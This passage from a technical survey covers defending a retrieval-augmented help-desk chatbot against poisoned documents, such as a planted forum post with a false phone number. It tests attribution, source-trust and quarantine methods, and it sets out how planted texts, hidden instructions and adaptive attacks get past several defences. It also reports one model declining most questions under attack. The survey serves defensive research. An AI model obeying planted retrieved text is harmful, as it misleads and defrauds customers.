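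The full evaluation covers seven datasets and 15 attacks, including attacks designed to evade RAGOrigin. In the main tests, with five question sets and nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged no more than 3% of the benign passages and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. On one question set, its accuracy was at least 98% both when users paraphrased the targeted question and when they reported the wrong answer in their own words. The second case matters for help desks, where customers rarely copy the chatbot's exact reply. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics cards, and the calls to a commercial model cost at most $0.0004.

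The wider search seems to matter more than the averaging. On the same question set, each of the three scores alone was at least 89% accurate. But when RAGOrigin examined only the top five passages, it missed between 35% and 80% of the planted texts in six of the nine attacks, probably because all five passages were often planted and the clustering then put some of them in the benign group.

Brackwell's case also differs from these tests in the number of planted texts, which could hurt accuracy. By default, the researchers planted five texts per question, all supporting one answer, so the planted group was easy to separate from the rest. With a single forum post, the clustering has fewer planted texts to group.

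RAGOrigin also depends on honest reports. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong, and the method would trace that answer to the legitimate document that supported it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person verify reports before the operator removes anything.

### Testing passages in combination

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both score passages one at a time. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, also takes into account how they work together. Let v(R) be the probability of the bad answer when the model has only the passages in R. For n passages in all, the Shapley value of passage i is

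φ(i) = Σ [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] · [v(R with i) − v(R)],

where the sum runs over every set R that leaves out i. In other words, add the passages to an empty prompt one by one, note how much the probability rises when i joins, and average that rise over all possible orders.

If either of two planted posts can produce the false phone number alone, whichever is added first raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each post is added before the other in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.5. If the attack needs both posts, the second one added raises the probability instead, and each still gets 0.5. The innocent ticket gets 0 in both cases. Leave-one-out would have missed the planted posts when either was enough, and the single-passage test would have missed them when both were needed.

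The drawback is that calculating exact values requires running the model once for every possible set of passages. Five passages form 32 sets, so Brackwell could calculate exact values for a flagged answer with 32 runs. With 50 passages there are more than a million billion sets, so the operator has to estimate the values from a sample of random orderings of the passages.

TracLLM reduces the work for long prompts by testing groups of passages. The operator chooses K, the number of suspects to name, and the search then works as follows:

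1. Divide the passages into more than K groups.
2. Estimate how much each group contributes to the bad answer.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and score again, until every group is a single passage.

TracLLM runs this search with leave-one-out, the single-passage test and sampled Shapley values, and gives each passage the highest of its scores. The table compares TracLLM with these three methods and with ContextCite, which reruns the model on random subsets of passages and fits a regression to the results. Each figure is the share of passages named as causes that were planted. Each question had 50 retrieved passages and five planted texts.

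| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 27% | 34% | 19–33 |
| Single passage | 87% | 77% | 75% | 2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 82% | 75% | 71% | 108–152 |
| ContextCite | 83% | 74% | 74% | 102–180 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 78% | 96–144 |

TracLLM was only slightly more accurate than the single-passage test and took about 50 to 80 times as long. The extra time is worthwhile when planted texts work together. In the attack with the entertainment magazine, TracLLM found 91% of the planted texts, compared with 36% for the single-passage test.

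TracLLM is faster than sampled Shapley values on very long prompts. When Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents of more than 10,000 words, TracLLM took 6 to 11 minutes to trace each answer, compared with 28 to 71 minutes for sampled Shapley values at similar accuracy.

TracLLM always returns K passages, however many the attacker planted, which causes trouble for a recurrence count. With one planted text per question and K set to five, it found 92% of the planted texts, but only 18% of the passages it returned were planted. If Brackwell used this setting, nearly every flagged session would add four innocent documents to the count. Setting K to one would avoid that but could miss a second planted post. A better option is to discard any returned passage whose score is close to zero.

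The same study measured how unreliable a model's own citations become under attack. Of the passages GPT-4o cited for its wrong answers, 77% to 88% were planted. After the researchers added a sentence to each planted text telling the model not to cite it, the share fell to between 37% and 55%.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same university, is much faster. It measures how much attention the model gives each passage while producing the answer. Planted texts that support each other split this attention between them, so the method repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages and averages the results. When tracing planted instructions on HotpotQA, 95% of the passages it identified were planted, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds per answer instead of more than 100. Brackwell would need access to the model's internal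 values, but if its chatbot runs on a closed model, Brackwell can use an open model instead for the tracing.

### Finding the words responsible

Naming a passage still leaves a reviewer to work out what is wrong with it. The attacker might have hidden one false sentence in a long and otherwise useful post. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, present RAGCharacter, a tool that tries to locate the exact words. While the system answers questions normally, the tool logs the prompt and the position of each passage in it. After someone flags an answer, it returns to that prompt and works inwards:

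1. Find the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, mask those words and rerun the model. If the wrong answer disappears, stop.
2. Otherwise, mask up to five passages, one at a time, and choose the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Do the same with up to five sentences in that passage, then with up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. Shorten the best phrase by repeated halving, in at most six steps.

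If the wrong answer persists, the tool keeps the mask in place and starts another round, up to three in total. This may let it find two planted posts that support each other, by masking one and then searching for the other. A full round takes about 30 reruns, but many cases end after the first.

Cui and Liu compared the words RAGCharacter marked with the words the attacker had planted, using character-level F1. Averaged over six models, F1 ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. They also adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to mark phrases, and these versions scored between 0.36 and 0.82 on Natural Questions with four open models.

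The evaluation probably overstates how well the tool works. It covers only cases where the model's output matched a planted wrong answer, and the marked words that count towards the score come mainly from a text search for that answer. Cui and Liu acknowledge that this may favour attacks that state the false answer openly. Hidden instructions that never state the resulting answer would be harder to find.

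The study also suggests that some newer models produce fewer bad answers to trace. The older open models usually repeated the planted falsehood on Natural Questions. GPT-5 mini declined to answer in 88% to 97% of cases across the two question sets and repeated the falsehood in 3% to 10%. Declining this often is also a problem, because the customer still doesn't learn whether she can return the router.

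The phone number might be the most useful result for Brackwell. Once RAGCharacter has marked it, staff can search the corpus for other posts that contain it, including posts that have not yet been retrieved for any customer's question. If the admission records are complete, they can then use a lookup like RAGtrap's to identify who supplied each post without further model calls.

### Adding attribution to the recurrence count

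The recurrence score counts every document in a flagged session. With attribution, Brackwell can count only the documents that it blames for the bad answer. For a flagged session s, let B(s) be the set of blamed documents. The blame count of document d is the number of flagged sessions where B(s) includes d. Dividing this count by the number of sessions that used d, flagged or not, gives a blame rate that can replace the flag rate.

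In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, suppose attribution blames the planted post P in 95% of the flagged sessions that P attacked, and wrongly blames any other document in 3% of them, which is close to the published results. For sessions that the detector flagged by mistake, assume the worst case, that attribution blames every document in the table that the session used.

| Document | Sessions | Flags | Flag rate | Blame count | Blame rate |
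|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted post P | 40 | 32 | 80% | 30 | 75% |
| Old ticket | 50 | 28 | 56% | 1 | 2% |
| Manual page | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Returns policy | 2,000 | 52 | 2.6% | 21 | 1% |
| Setup guide | 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 30 | 1% |

Attribution helps most with the old ticket, because all of the ticket's flags came from sessions it shared with P. Attribution would clear the ticket even if it had never appeared without P, a case that no regression can resolve. Brackwell still needs the earlier corrections, as the other rows show. In this worst case, attribution assigns blame to the setup guide as often as to P, so a raw blame count would be misleading. The manual page still has a perfect rate from a single mistaken flag, so small counts need smoothing.

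Attribution also reduces the number of innocent documents that look suspicious by chance. In the earlier example of 100,000 innocent documents, about 98 had two or more flags. If attribution instead picks one of the five documents at random in each falsely flagged session, a document's chance of being blamed falls from 1% to 0.2% per session, and only about four documents would be blamed two or more times. Brackwell could then act when a document has been blamed twice instead of waiting for three flags, so fewer customers would receive the false number.

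Attribution would eliminate some false flags. If a user typed the hostile instructions, the chatbot will probably misbehave even after Brackwell removes all the passages from the prompt. The attribution method should then return an empty list of documents, which neither TracLLM nor RAGOrigin does without an extra check.

However, attribution can also miss the planted document. If the detector catches a share h of attacked sessions and attribution identifies the planted document in a share g of those, identifying it k times takes k/(hg) attacked sessions on average. With h at 80% and g at 95%, three identifications take about four attacked sessions, almost the same as three detector flags. If g fell to 20%, roughly what RAGForensics achieved against some of the refusal attacks, they would take about 19.

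Attribution also needs a particular bad answer or action to explain. A text classifier may flag a session because it detected the forum post's hidden instructions, even though the model ignored them. That session is useful evidence against the post, and the ordinary recurrence count includes it, but the blame count leaves it out because the model didn't produce a bad answer or action.

A document can also cause a bad answer without being malicious. A customer who lost money might quote the attacker's phone number in a support ticket that later enters the corpus. If the chatbot repeats the number from that ticket, attribution will correctly identify the ticket as a cause, although a victim wrote it. The same ticket could be linked to many bad answers, so a reviewer needs to read a document before deciding that someone planted it.

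Attribution errors can repeat, as a text classifier's errors do. A judge that misreads one manual page will probably misread it in every flagged session. Using two methods that work differently, such as RAGOrigin and directly testing the effect of removing passages, would make such mistakes easier to spot.

No published study appears to have tested attribution and recurrence together. The attribution studies score each wrong answer separately, and nearly all of those answers came from real attacks. Most of Brackwell's flagged sessions contain no attack, so before relying on the blame count, Brackwell would need to measure how often each method attributes an answer to an unpoisoned document in those sessions.

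Cost should not prevent Brackwell from trying this. At two seconds and $0.0004 per answer, RAGOrigin could process one answer from each of the 132 flagged sessions in under five minutes for about five cents, given similar hardware. Computing exact Shapley values for the same answers would take about 4,200 runs of the model. Brackwell should trace each answer soon after the session is flagged, before it changes the model or deletes the logged question. Small changes to the corpus may not matter much, since RAGOrigin was still at least 98% accurate when Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant texts per question between the bad answer and the investigation.

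Brackwell should keep the ordinary flag count alongside the blame count to find documents with many flags and few blames. Such a document may be an innocent companion like the old ticket, or it may be half of an attack like Thornton's, in which a harmless-looking "sleeper" document supports another that contains the instructions. A single-passage test would miss the sleeper, so Brackwell should do the extra runs needed to compute Shapley values for these documents.

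## Judging documents that have no attack history by their source

A forum reply that enters Brackwell's corpus tonight has not appeared in any session, so there are no flags to count or bad answers to trace back to it. The only provenance evidence is who supplied it. Source trust is the weight a system gives a document because of its supplier, before the document has a record of its own. An operator can use source trust to refuse documents from unverified suppliers or to rank passages from trusted suppliers higher. The operator can also learn from feedback which suppliers to trust.

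### Refusing documents without a valid signature

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a defence for US government chatbots that answer questions about taxes and benefits. It borrows a practice from software distribution, where publishers sign programs so that users can check their origin. RAGShield requires the supplier to sign the document's hash, the source's name and the time, and it rejects any document whose signature is missing or invalid. In the RAGtrap design, by contrast, the operator signs its own record of each passage.

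Each source also has a trust score, τ. The table shows Patil's five tiers, with a possible equivalent for each at Brackwell.

| Trust (τ) | Government documents | Brackwell equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Laws and federal regulations | Returns policy |
| 0.8 | Agency publications | Manuals |
| 0.6 | Audit reports, memos between agencies | Reseller's product pages |
| 0.3 | Public comments | Forum posts and support tickets |
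| 0.1 | Unsigned or older documents | Files of unknown origin |

Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no such signature yet. As a stopgap, the design allows weaker checks but gives documents that pass them less trust. For example, a document that the system can only trace to the right web address gets a trust score of at most 0.5.

Refusing documents also leaves questions unanswered. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a service can trust a curated corpus, but no curated corpus covers every question. If Brackwell refused all forum posts, it would keep out the false phone number, but it might also lose the only document about an obscure firmware fault.

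Signatures don't stop an employee who has a valid key. RAGShield therefore compares each new document's embedding with those of documents already in the corpus. It flags the new document if it resembles an authoritative one without being nearly identical, if too few existing documents resemble it, or if it lies far from the centre of its topic.

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of attacker.

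| Attacker | Attack documents | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 15 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 10 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 10 | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a file | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 20 | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

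As expected, signatures stopped the outsiders but had no effect on the insiders. The zeros in the last column don't show that signatures improve on the content checks, because the content checks also scored zero without signatures. Nor do they show any benefit from ranking by trust, because the results were the same when Patil set the influence of trust to zero.

The attacks were also weak, succeeding on 8% to 13% of the questions with no defence, whereas PoisonedRAG exceeded 90%. One likely reason is that Patil planted 8 to 20 documents for 200 questions, while Zou and colleagues planted five for every question. Patil also simulated the signatures and the rival defences, and did not test the system end to end with a deployed language model.

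RAGShield raised no false alarms, but the only new documents Patil describes are the attacks. An operator would need to know how many honest new documents the checks reject. That number could be high, because the contradiction check looks for an embedding similarity between 0.55 and 0.92 to an authoritative document. Many honest forum replies about returns probably fall in that range when compared with the returns policy.

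The content checks rely on the existing corpus being clean. When Patil poisoned 2% of it in advance, attacks still failed, but at 5% they succeeded 5.7% of the time and at 10% about 13% of the time. The checks also don't cover changes to existing documents. In another test, an insider changed one number in each of 20 existing passages, such as a date from 1788 to 1789. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time with every layer on. Comparing hashes would catch such edits, if changed documents must go through admission again.

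All these results come from the first version of RAGShield. According to *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the current version addresses a different problem, checking each numerical claim against a registry built from several sources to detect numbers that insiders have altered in legitimate documents.

### Why a small unsigned share can be enough

Patil also offers a proof that signatures limit what an outsider can achieve. If a share p of the corpus has valid signatures and the attacker can't forge one, the claimed bound is

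success with signatures ≤ (1 − p) × success without them.

Suppose Brackwell's corpus has 100,000 passages, 99% of them signed, and an attack on it would succeed 90% of the time without signatures. By this formula, the attack's success rate cannot exceed 0.9%. The reasoning is that the attacker can plant text only in the small unsigned part of the corpus.

But an attacker needs only a few unsigned passages. The 500 texts that Zou and colleagues planted in the Natural Questions corpus made up less than 0.02% of it, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. If Brackwell accepts unsigned forum posts, the attacker can add five of them for one question, and p hardly changes. If the retriever ranks by similarity alone, those posts can fill all five places in the results. The attack could then still succeed about 90% of the time, even if 99% of the corpus is signed.

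An outsider's success rate depends on whether the system still accepts unsigned documents. If it refuses all new ones and the older unsigned documents are clean, the rate is zero whatever p is. If it makes exceptions, the attacker can use them. The formula would be right if the attacker could only alter existing unsigned documents and each question depended on one document chosen at random. Signing 99% of the corpus would then protect 99% of the questions.

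### Ranking trusted passages higher

Brackwell probably wants to keep its forum posts but give them less weight. RAGShield does this by multiplying similarity by trust:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) · τ(d)^α,

where α controls how much trust matters. Suppose the planted post has a similarity of 0.82 to the customer's question and the returns policy has 0.50. With α = 1, the post's score falls to 0.25 and the policy wins. With α = 0.25, the post scores 0.61 and still comes first. RAGShield also sets a minimum trust for sensitive subjects, such as 0.6 for financial questions and 0.8 for legal or medical ones.

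*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested the version with α = 1 on 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. It set trust by source type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Over ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and for two questions it rose.

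That is a useful gain in quality but very little protection, even though every misleading document carried a low-trust label. The reranker chose from only 15 candidates per question, so there may have been too few good documents on the subject to replace the bad ones. Misleading documents with falsely raised trust labels were even harder to suppress.

Mohanty and colleagues add the evidence up instead. Their trust score is

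trust(d) = 0.45 prov(d) + 0.35 c(d) + 0.20 rel(d),

and the system drops any document that scores below 0.35. The provenance term, prov(d), is 1.0 for sources on an approved list and 0.5 for unknown ones. The consistency term, c(d), measures how much of the document's wording also appears in the other retrieved documents. Relevance, rel(d), gets the smallest weight because attackers write their texts to be relevant.

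A document from an approved source scores at least 0.45, so the system never drops it. This protects genuine documents, but it would also protect a planted one if an attacker took over an approved account.

In the experiments, the planted documents carried the tag "POISONED", which gave them a provenance of 0.1. Mohanty and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, because an operator who could tag the attacker's documents on arrival would not need the defence. With an ordinary label, each planted document would have scored 0.18 higher. Even with the tag, the system could easily keep a planted document. One with a consistency of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.8 scores 0.42 with the tag and 0.60 with an ordinary label, both above the threshold.

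TriShieldRAG has two other stages: a filter that screens each document's text, and a panel of three language models that vote on the answer. TriShieldRAG cut the success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%, but the source tags contributed almost nothing to this drop. The filter removed the planted texts because each one repeated the target question word for word, which gave it a score of exactly 0.5, the filter's threshold.

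The researchers then left out the question and gave each planted text an ordinary title. All 500 texts passed the filter, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it. So the tags don't explain the good result. The bad result counts more heavily against the defence because it failed even with the tags, which no real operator would have.

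The consistency term caused much of the failure. Texts planted for the same question repeat one claim in similar words, so they support each other. On Natural Questions, they looked more consistent than the genuine documents once they made up about a fifth of the retrieved set. When the panel disagreed, the system discarded the documents with the lowest trust, which at that point were often the genuine ones. Brackwell's single forum post would be a milder case, since the attack succeeded 13% of the time with one planted document among five and 42% with two.

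Voting by source would limit how much an attacker gains by repeating a claim. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), the system answers the question separately from each source's documents, then adds up the votes for each answer, weighted by each source's reliability. Five posts from one account would then count as one vote. But the system has to generate an answer for every source, which takes a lot of computation if each forum account counts as a separate source. Estimating reliability also usually requires paying people to check facts.

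### When high similarity outweighs low trust

*Utility Under Attack* examines a weighted sum in more detail, using Aegis, an open-source memory store for AI agents. The agent answers questions about long chat histories by retrieving earlier exchanges. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored memories and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A four-stage content screen rejected none of them because they contained false facts but no instructions.

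That left the ranking as the only defence. Aegis scores each memory by

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust + other terms.

Trust is 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity, multiplied by w_s, is greater than its disadvantage in trust, multiplied by w_t. It therefore needs a similarity advantage of more than

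0.7 · w_t / w_s.

Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, so their similarity to the questions was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence, well above the margin. Accuracy with the defence was 32%, which was not statistically different from accuracy without it.

Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy recovered to 48%, and a false memory ranked first for only 2% of the questions. But the new weights also kept legitimate untrusted memories from ranking first. Similarity can't exceed 1 here, so once a trusted memory has a similarity above about 0.46, no untrusted memory can outrank it. In a store with about 250 exchanges on related subjects, such a trusted memory nearly always exists.

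Two further tests show what this costs:

- In the first, about 19% of the memories were honest but untrusted, alongside the false ones. The new weights raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. None of the honest untrusted memories contained an answer, however, so removing them only cleared away distractions.
- In the second, there were no false memories, but the genuine answers came from untrusted channels. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, because the ranking excluded the evidence for every one of the 120 questions.

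The second test is an extreme case, but the loss should grow in proportion to the share of questions that only forum posts answer. If that share is a tenth at Brackwell, these weights would lose about a tenth of the answers. At least the agent declined to answer in 96% of cases instead of inventing something, so a Brackwell customer would know to call the help desk.

Multiplying by trust has a similar problem. With α = 1, a forum post with a trust of 0.3 can score no more than 0.3, so any official passage with a similarity above 0.3 will outrank it. A smaller α lets through more forum posts, both legitimate and planted.

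*Utility Under Attack* proposes a cap on the number of retrieved passages from untrusted sources, but does not test it. Brackwell might reserve three of the five places for its own documents and leave two for the forum. Planted posts could then fill at most two places, however similar they were to the query, and a useful post about a firmware fault could still get in. This looks better than tuning the weights, though a single planted post may be enough for the attack to succeed.

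The cap also depends on correct labels. A Brackwell employee might paste an attacker's forum reply into a manual, or the chatbot might summarise the reply and store the summary as its own work. The attacker's text would then have a trusted label.

### Learning trust from feedback

A fixed tier treats every forum account alike, although some customers have given good advice for years. Feedback can distinguish these customers from other accounts. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, spread verdicts on a few documents to related ones, so that unreviewed documents also get scores.

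Their method, TrustPropRAG, links documents that come from the same source or that a language model judges to support each other. It adds a different kind of link between documents that contradict each other. Each link between documents i and j has a weight w_ij from 0 to 1. The system then finds the trust scores, also from 0 to 1, that minimise

Σ_support w_ij (τ_i − τ_j)² + Σ_contradict w_ij (τ_i + τ_j − 1)² + λ Σ_feedback (τ_i − y_i)².

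The first sum pulls linked documents towards the same score. The second keeps the system from fully trusting both sides of a contradiction. The third holds each reviewed document's score near its verdict, y_i, which is close to 1 for reliable documents and close to 0 for unreliable ones. The constant λ sets the weight of the feedback.

Suppose the attacker posts the false phone number from a stolen account. The post contradicts the returns policy, which has a trust score of 0.95, through a link of weight 0.8. It also shares a source with one earlier post from the account, which scores 0.95 and has a link of weight 1. If those two scores stay fixed, the new post's best score is

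(1 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) / 1.8 = 0.55.

With five good earlier posts instead of one, it rises to 0.83. A long record of good posts can outweigh a direct contradiction of the company's policy, so attackers have a reason to steal old accounts.

TrustPropRAG ranks passages by adding 0.6 times the trust score to 0.4 times the similarity. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, a trust gap of more than two-thirds outweighs any difference in similarity. The system therefore excludes strongly distrusted documents, much as Aegis did with its second set of weights.

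Li and Chen tested TrustPropRAG on three sets of 300 questions, with false documents planted for half of the questions and verdicts on 30% of all documents. Factual documents made up 38% to 57% of the top five documents with ordinary retrieval, and 77% to 96% with TrustPropRAG. Answers contained the correct one 3 to 11 percentage points more often with TrustPropRAG than with the best alternative. Verdicts on just 10% of the documents gave most of the benefit, and some of it remained when 40% of the verdicts were wrong.

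The source links made the task easier than it would be at Brackwell. Two of the question sets do not record sources, so Li and Chen invented them, and they put factual and false documents in separate groups. One verdict on a false document therefore counted against other false documents and never directly against a true one. A comparison on those two sets shows how much this helped:

| Method | Factual documents in top five | Correct answers |
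|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 51% | 31% |
| Verdicts applied only to reviewed documents | 62% | 36% |
| Verdicts spread through agreement and contradiction | 79% | 44% |
| Source links added | 92% | 49% |

The third row is the fairer guide, and the improvement there is still substantial. It is uncertain whether that improvement would hold against an attacker, because the wrong verdicts in the noise test fell on documents at random, whereas an attacker could direct false complaints at the returns policy. The method also compares every pair of documents, which took 10 to 18 minutes for roughly 1,000 documents. At the same rate per pair, 100,000 documents would take more than three months, so Brackwell would have to compare only documents on the same subject.

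Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, score whole sources instead of documents. In their system, each data owner keeps its own collection, and a shared record holds a reliability score R_i for each source. After an answer that used document d from source i, the score changes as follows:

- R_i ← R_i + f(d) if the answer was correct
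- R_i ← R_i − f(d) if the answer was wrong

Here f(d) estimates how much document d contributed to the answer, for example by averaging Shapley values over its sentences. If the answer did not draw on the retrieved documents, R_i stays the same but a separate usefulness score falls, and the system queries sources with low usefulness less often. To rank documents, the system rescales the reliability scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them with the reranker's scores.

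The researchers simulated six sources with 0% to 100% of their material corrupted. In one set-up, all six held the same documents but with different amounts of corrupted text. In the other, each source held different documents. The ranges in the table cover two ways of calculating f(d).

| Sources | Model | Accuracy without source scores | With learned scores | With clean sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
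| Same documents | Llama 3.2, 3B | 31% | 43–50% | 44% |
| Same documents | Llama 3.1, 8B | 37% | 43–47% | 49% |
| Different documents | Llama 3.2, 3B | 29% | 30–31% | 44% |
| Different documents | Llama 3.1, 8B | 34% | 37% | 49% |

The figures for learned scores leave out the first 500 questions, which may be why one of them exceeds the result for clean sources. Learned trust worked well when the most reliable source could answer every question. It helped far less when the sources held different documents, because the system favoured the most reliable source even when another had the relevant page. Brackwell is closer to the second case, since its manuals and forum cover different things.

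Lu and colleagues store the scores on a blockchain so that no single company can quietly change them. This would help if a reseller disputed its rating. The blockchain protects the record of the feedback, but the feedback itself may still be false.

### How learned trust can entrench mistakes

In the set-up with the same documents, the cleanest source supplied about 40% of the documents used for the first 100 questions and over 80% later on. Its high score led the system to use it more, which produced more correct answers and raised the score further. The source deserved its lead because the system checked each answer against a known correct one. Brackwell has no known correct answers to check against, so if it judges sources by its own flags and customers' reactions, the same loop can reinforce an error.

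The customer who received the false phone number sees a clear answer and clicks "helpful", and the attacker's account gains trust that evening. The system then ranks the account's posts higher, so more customers see them and click "helpful". Complaints about stolen card details arrive three weeks later. By then the account might have 60 favourable verdicts, and with a running total like R_i, it would take about as many unfavourable ones of the same size to cancel them.

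The rescaling in Lu and colleagues' formula can make early luck matter more. All six sources start with a score of 10. If one answer raises a source to 10.4 while the others stay at 10, rescaling turns the 10.4 into 1 and the 10s into 0. That source gets the full bonus for reliability after a single question, whether or not it is the best one.

A source that is wrongly distrusted can stay distrusted because it is retrieved too rarely to rebuild its reputation. Suppose a text classifier wrongly flags a reseller's product page, and the lower trust cuts the reseller's appearances from 100 sessions a month to five. Collecting the 60 clean sessions needed to restore its reputation would take a year instead of about 18 days. If the system stops retrieving the reseller's pages altogether, it gets no new evidence about them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon saw this in a small test of a similar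 update rule. After ten questions, the trust scores of government and peer-reviewed sources had risen, but those of blogs, user posts and two other types had not changed because none of them had reached the top five.

The loop is hardest to notice when trust influences the verdicts as well as the ranking. A checker that marks an answer as wrong when it contradicts a trusted source will approve any falsehood that source supplies. Brackwell should therefore update trust only from evidence that does not depend on trust, such as a reviewer's decision or a confirmed complaint. It should also wait a few weeks before counting a session as clean. To give distrusted sources a chance to regain trust, it can replay old questions with their documents included, without showing the answers to customers.

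Brackwell can also limit how long source trust matters. The smoothed flag rate from the recurrence score starts every document at the base rate for the whole corpus. It could start each document at a rate for its source, r_s, instead:

(a + m·r_s) / (a + b + m),

where a and b are the document's flagged and unflagged sessions, and m is the number of imaginary sessions. Let r_s be 5% for new forum accounts and 0.5% for Brackwell's own manuals, with m = 20. Before anyone has used them, a forum post looks ten times as suspicious as a manual page. After three flags in four sessions, the post scores 17% and the page 13%, so a planted page under a trusted name would stand out almost as quickly. An honest post with 80 clean sessions would drop to 1%, even if its author's account was new.

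## Quarantining, removing and restoring documents

Suppose the system has used the planted forum post in four sessions, and Brackwell's detector has flagged three of them. Someone has to decide whether to keep serving the post while staff investigate. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and advises operators to write a short-term containment plan before deploying a system.

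### The steps in order

Brackwell could follow the eight steps below. Several come from the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) by the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS.

1. Save the evidence. Brackwell copies the post, its admission record, the log entries for every session that used it and the state of the vector database. The framework tells responders to make such copies before they contain an attack. The copies belong in storage that the retriever can't search.
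2. Quarantine the post. Brackwell takes it out of the search index but keeps it on file. It also blocks the post's identifier and content hash, or the next crawl of the forum could put the post back.
3. Have a person read it. The reviewer should read the extracted text, because most of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible on the page itself. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists checks of a document's authenticity, including its metadata, authorship, signatures and hashes. These can help confirm which account wrote the post, but the reviewer still has to ask the returns team whether the authorisation code exists.
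4. Rerun the affected questions without the post. If the false phone number persists, a second planted post may have moved up into the results. The reruns also show which good answers get worse without the post.
5. Check what else the source supplied, and search for near-copies from other accounts. *CleanBase* (2026), which presents a method for finding malicious documents, relies on the observation that documents planted for the same question tend to be very similar.
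6. Delete the post or restore it. If Brackwell restores it, staff should record who cleared it and why.
7. Purge whatever the system made from a deleted post. A cached answer, a chatbot summary or an old backup of the index can keep giving out the false number after the post has gone.
8. Tell the affected customers. The log shows whose answers contained the number, including those in sessions that nobody flagged.

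Sending warnings is the last of the eight steps, but Brackwell should do it as soon as the reviewer confirms that the number is false, because a customer who received the number this morning may call it this afternoon.

The first step depends on the logs that Brackwell already keeps. The Cloud Security Alliance lists prompts, outputs, tool calls and retrieval queries among the records that organisations should keep at a minimum. If the reviewer uses a language model to read these logs, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests running it in an isolated environment, in case an attacker targets the model too.

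### What official guidance covers

The same framework has two sample playbooks for cases similar to Brackwell's. One covers false tags on items in a recommendation system, and the other covers planted records in an AI agent's memory or knowledge base. In both, responders isolate the suspect item, have a person review it, clean or rebuild the index, and log the incident.

Documented practice is much harder to find. Four of the framework's five case studies describe attacks that researchers designed. The fifth, the 2019 breach at Capital One, involved cloud storage rather than retrieval.

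Other guidance covers corpus cleaning in less detail. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, explains RAG poisoning well. But its containment and eradication steps for attacks on AI systems deal mainly with sessions, models and training data, and none includes removing a document from a retrieval corpus. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) of the US standards agency NIST listed data poisoning and prompt injection among attacks on AI and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. In May 2026, NIST was still planning its updates.

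Security agencies have concentrated on prevention. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed, append-only record of changes to data, partly to help identify who supplied malicious material. It also advises organisations not to store suspicious data. This makes sense for incoming data, but after an attack Brackwell needs to keep a copy of the suspicious documents. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the agencies also want organisations to quarantine and test outside data before moving it into internal systems. Brackwell could quarantine and test new forum posts, although a false fact might well pass the tests.

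### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a suspect document is planted. Let H be the harm it does in a day if it is planted and stays in use, and W the harm of withholding it for a day if it is good. Quarantine has the lower expected cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)W, which means

p > W / (W + H).

The forum post and the router setup guide are both suspects. The system uses the post in three sessions a day and the guide in 200. In this example, if someone has tampered with the guide, the altered line misleads only three of those 200 customers.

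The costs here are invented. One in five customers who receive a false phone number calls it and loses $300, so the average loss is $60 per customer who receives the number. When the system withholds a document that customers need, half of them phone the help desk at $8 a call, so the average cost is $4 per affected session.

| | Forum post | Setup guide |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per day if planted and left in use (H) | $180 | $180 |
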